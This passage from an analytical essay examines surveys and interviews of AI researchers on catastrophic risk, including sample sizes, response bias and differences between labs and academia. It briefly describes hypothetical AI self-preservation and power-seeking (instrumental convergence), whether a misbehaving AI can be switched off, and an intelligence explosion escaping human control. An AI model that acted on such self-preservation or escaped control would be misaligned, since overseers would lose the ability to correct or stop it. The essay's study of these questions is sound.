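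The groups were smaller than the total of 111 suggests. Field reports 66.3 per cent academics, 16.3 per cent industry and 9.3 per cent safety researchers, with the rest in other work. No whole numbers of people out of 111 produce those percentages, but 57, 14 and 8 out of 86 do. The safety researchers' averages probably come from just seven people, because all nine match a whole number divided by seven, to two decimal places. Seven people from one fellowship can show that a community of worried specialists exists, but not how worried safety researchers are in general.

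Field also measured how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the name for the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.)

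People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

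Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises. If so, teaching them the arguments should make them more worried. Field tested this on a small scale by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell of CHAI and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

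Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes with an extract is much less exposure than years in the field. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people who find the danger plausible go on to read about it and some of them make it their job. The same explanation could account for the difference by field in the 2020 scenario survey.

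### Inside the labs in 2025

Field's next project did reach people at the most advanced labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them (14 per cent) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The labs in the study included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

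The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems could design better successors, which then designed even better ones, progress might speed up until people no longer controlled it. This scenario is known as an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Most participants at frontier labs saw a clear path to such systems. Academics were more divided. Several expected major obstacles, and most of the participants who felt little concern were academics. On this subject, people at labs took the dangerous scenario more seriously than people at universities did. One would expect the opposite if working for a lab simply made researchers play down bad news, although expecting rapid progress does not necessarily mean expecting a catastrophe.

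Participants' own explanations correspond to the three hypotheses about why an employer might matter:

- **Selection.** People at labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them.
- **Influence.** Every participant at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of these scenarios at work. One said that leaders brought up the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Participants also tended to describe their colleagues' views as similar to their own.
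- **Incentives.** Sceptics pointed out that labs depend on investors and therefore gain from exaggerating what their systems will do. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The student's remark complicates the argument that pressure to sound moderate may have lowered OpenAI's answers in 2021. By 2025, at least for this scenario, some of the pressure to sound sceptical came from universities. If that was also true in 2021, candid answers from academics would have widened the gap with OpenAI.

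Field and colleagues did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. They recruited partly through published work on self-improving AI and partly through personal contacts, so academics with no interest in the subject were unlikely to be recruited. The lab participants' job title was "research scientist", which doesn't show whether they worked on safety. Claude, an AI model, classified the interviews for the charts that compare the groups, and Field did the rest of the coding alone.

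### Panels of mixed experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger panel, in which 339 experts make forecasts about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. The organisers chose the members for their standing in their fields, so the panel is not a random sample of any of these groups.

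In the first three rounds, between June and the autumn of 2025, the institute found no systematic differences between the four groups. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons, of which 32 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people made all the forecasts, but it clearly doesn't show a large divide between the groups. Individual experts differed widely. When asked what share of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter said at least 50 per cent and the least optimistic quarter said 10 per cent or less.

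These forecasts covered progress and its effects, not catastrophe. They are also weak evidence of what people at labs think, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. If those 20 had given probabilities 20 points higher than the other 56, the industry average would have been only about five points higher than the average for the 56. The institute knows who the 20 are, but its announcement doesn't compare their forecasts with everyone else's.

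The panel's 2026 round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the probability of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. Comparing the lab staff's answers with those of the rest of the panel would come closest to repeating the 2021 comparison, though the question is about the number of deaths rather than existential catastrophe.

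For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT also asked a mixed group of 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. With practical, affordable precautions, five stayed above 10 per cent, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

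A catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. Humanity could recover from the first two, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The figures can't be compared with those from Bensinger or AI Impacts, and they don't suggest that experts have become several times more worried about extinction.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a panel from the AI industry, academia, government and the community. MIT's overview of the study mentions risk managers at banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and professors. It gives no response rate and no comparison of the experts by employer. Its results "by sector" show which parts of the economy are most exposed, with information, finance and national security at the top.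 The study used the Delphi method, in which experts typically see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This tends to make answers more similar, so even a published comparison might understate how much experts with different employers initially disagreed.

### Do the questions build in their answer?

The 2023 AI Impacts survey drew the most criticism, because headlines reported its median as a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He says many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Researchers who don't accept that assumption have to describe the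 consequences of something they think may never happen.

The assumption does not seem to have raised the survey's headline figure. The median was 5 per cent on the question about good and bad long-run outcomes, which includes the assumption, and 5 or 10 per cent on the questions about extinction, which do not. The extinction questions refer only to "future AI advances" or future systems, so a respondent who expects no such machine can answer zero.

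Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. This criticism is harder to answer, because Grace concedes that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents had in mind, and that some of them wrote about harms other than extinction.

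Other critics objected to the funding of the 2023 survey, which came from Open Philanthropy, one of the employers in the 2021 survey. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so nobody needs to please a funder, and that much of the money went to respondents. The payment was usually $50 and was meant to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

The most serious worry is who chose to answer. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. People who had given the subject little or no thought still had a median of 5 per cent, so the figure did not come from committed worriers.

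These are good answers to the claim that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. They do less to rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics like Dietterich stayed away. From a tiny informal poll, Grace estimates that up to about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, but considers this unlikely and its effect small. The effect might not be small, because for every 15 people who took part, 85 did not, and a tenth of those is 8.5. If all of those would have answered zero, the median of the enlarged group would fall at about the 22nd percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was probably around 1 per cent. This is an extreme case, since people who refuse because of their opinions would not all answer zero, but the 5 per cent median is less secure than the number of respondents makes it look.

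Recruitment can matter even more when people volunteer because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard of people attending an event on this question. Before the event, the median answer among 89 of them was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the AI researchers' figure. The answers of the 25 people from academia did not differ significantly from those of the other 64.

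A slanted question or a skewed sample distorts a comparison between sectors only if it affects one sector more than another. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suggested that junior people and those keen to be heard are more likely to reply. If senior staff at labs ignore such emails more often than professors do, the industry figure would come disproportionately from junior employees. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents on several characteristics and found, for example, that women were a third less likely than average to take part. Its published account gives no such figure for people at labs.
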